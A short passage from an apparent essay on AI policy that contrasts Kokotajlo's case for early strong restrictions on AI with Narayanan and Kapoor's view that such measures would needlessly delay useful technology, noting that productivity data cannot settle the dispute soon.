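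Restrictions on AI itself are harder to judge this way. If Kokotajlo is right, waiting for growth data could mean losing the chance to act. Even a modest probability that he is right would therefore justify strong measures, and the evidence for them would have to come from tests of the models. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, those measures would delay useful technology for years to address a danger that society had time to manage. Productivity figures can't settle the disagreement soon, because both views are compatible with several more years of ordinary growth.
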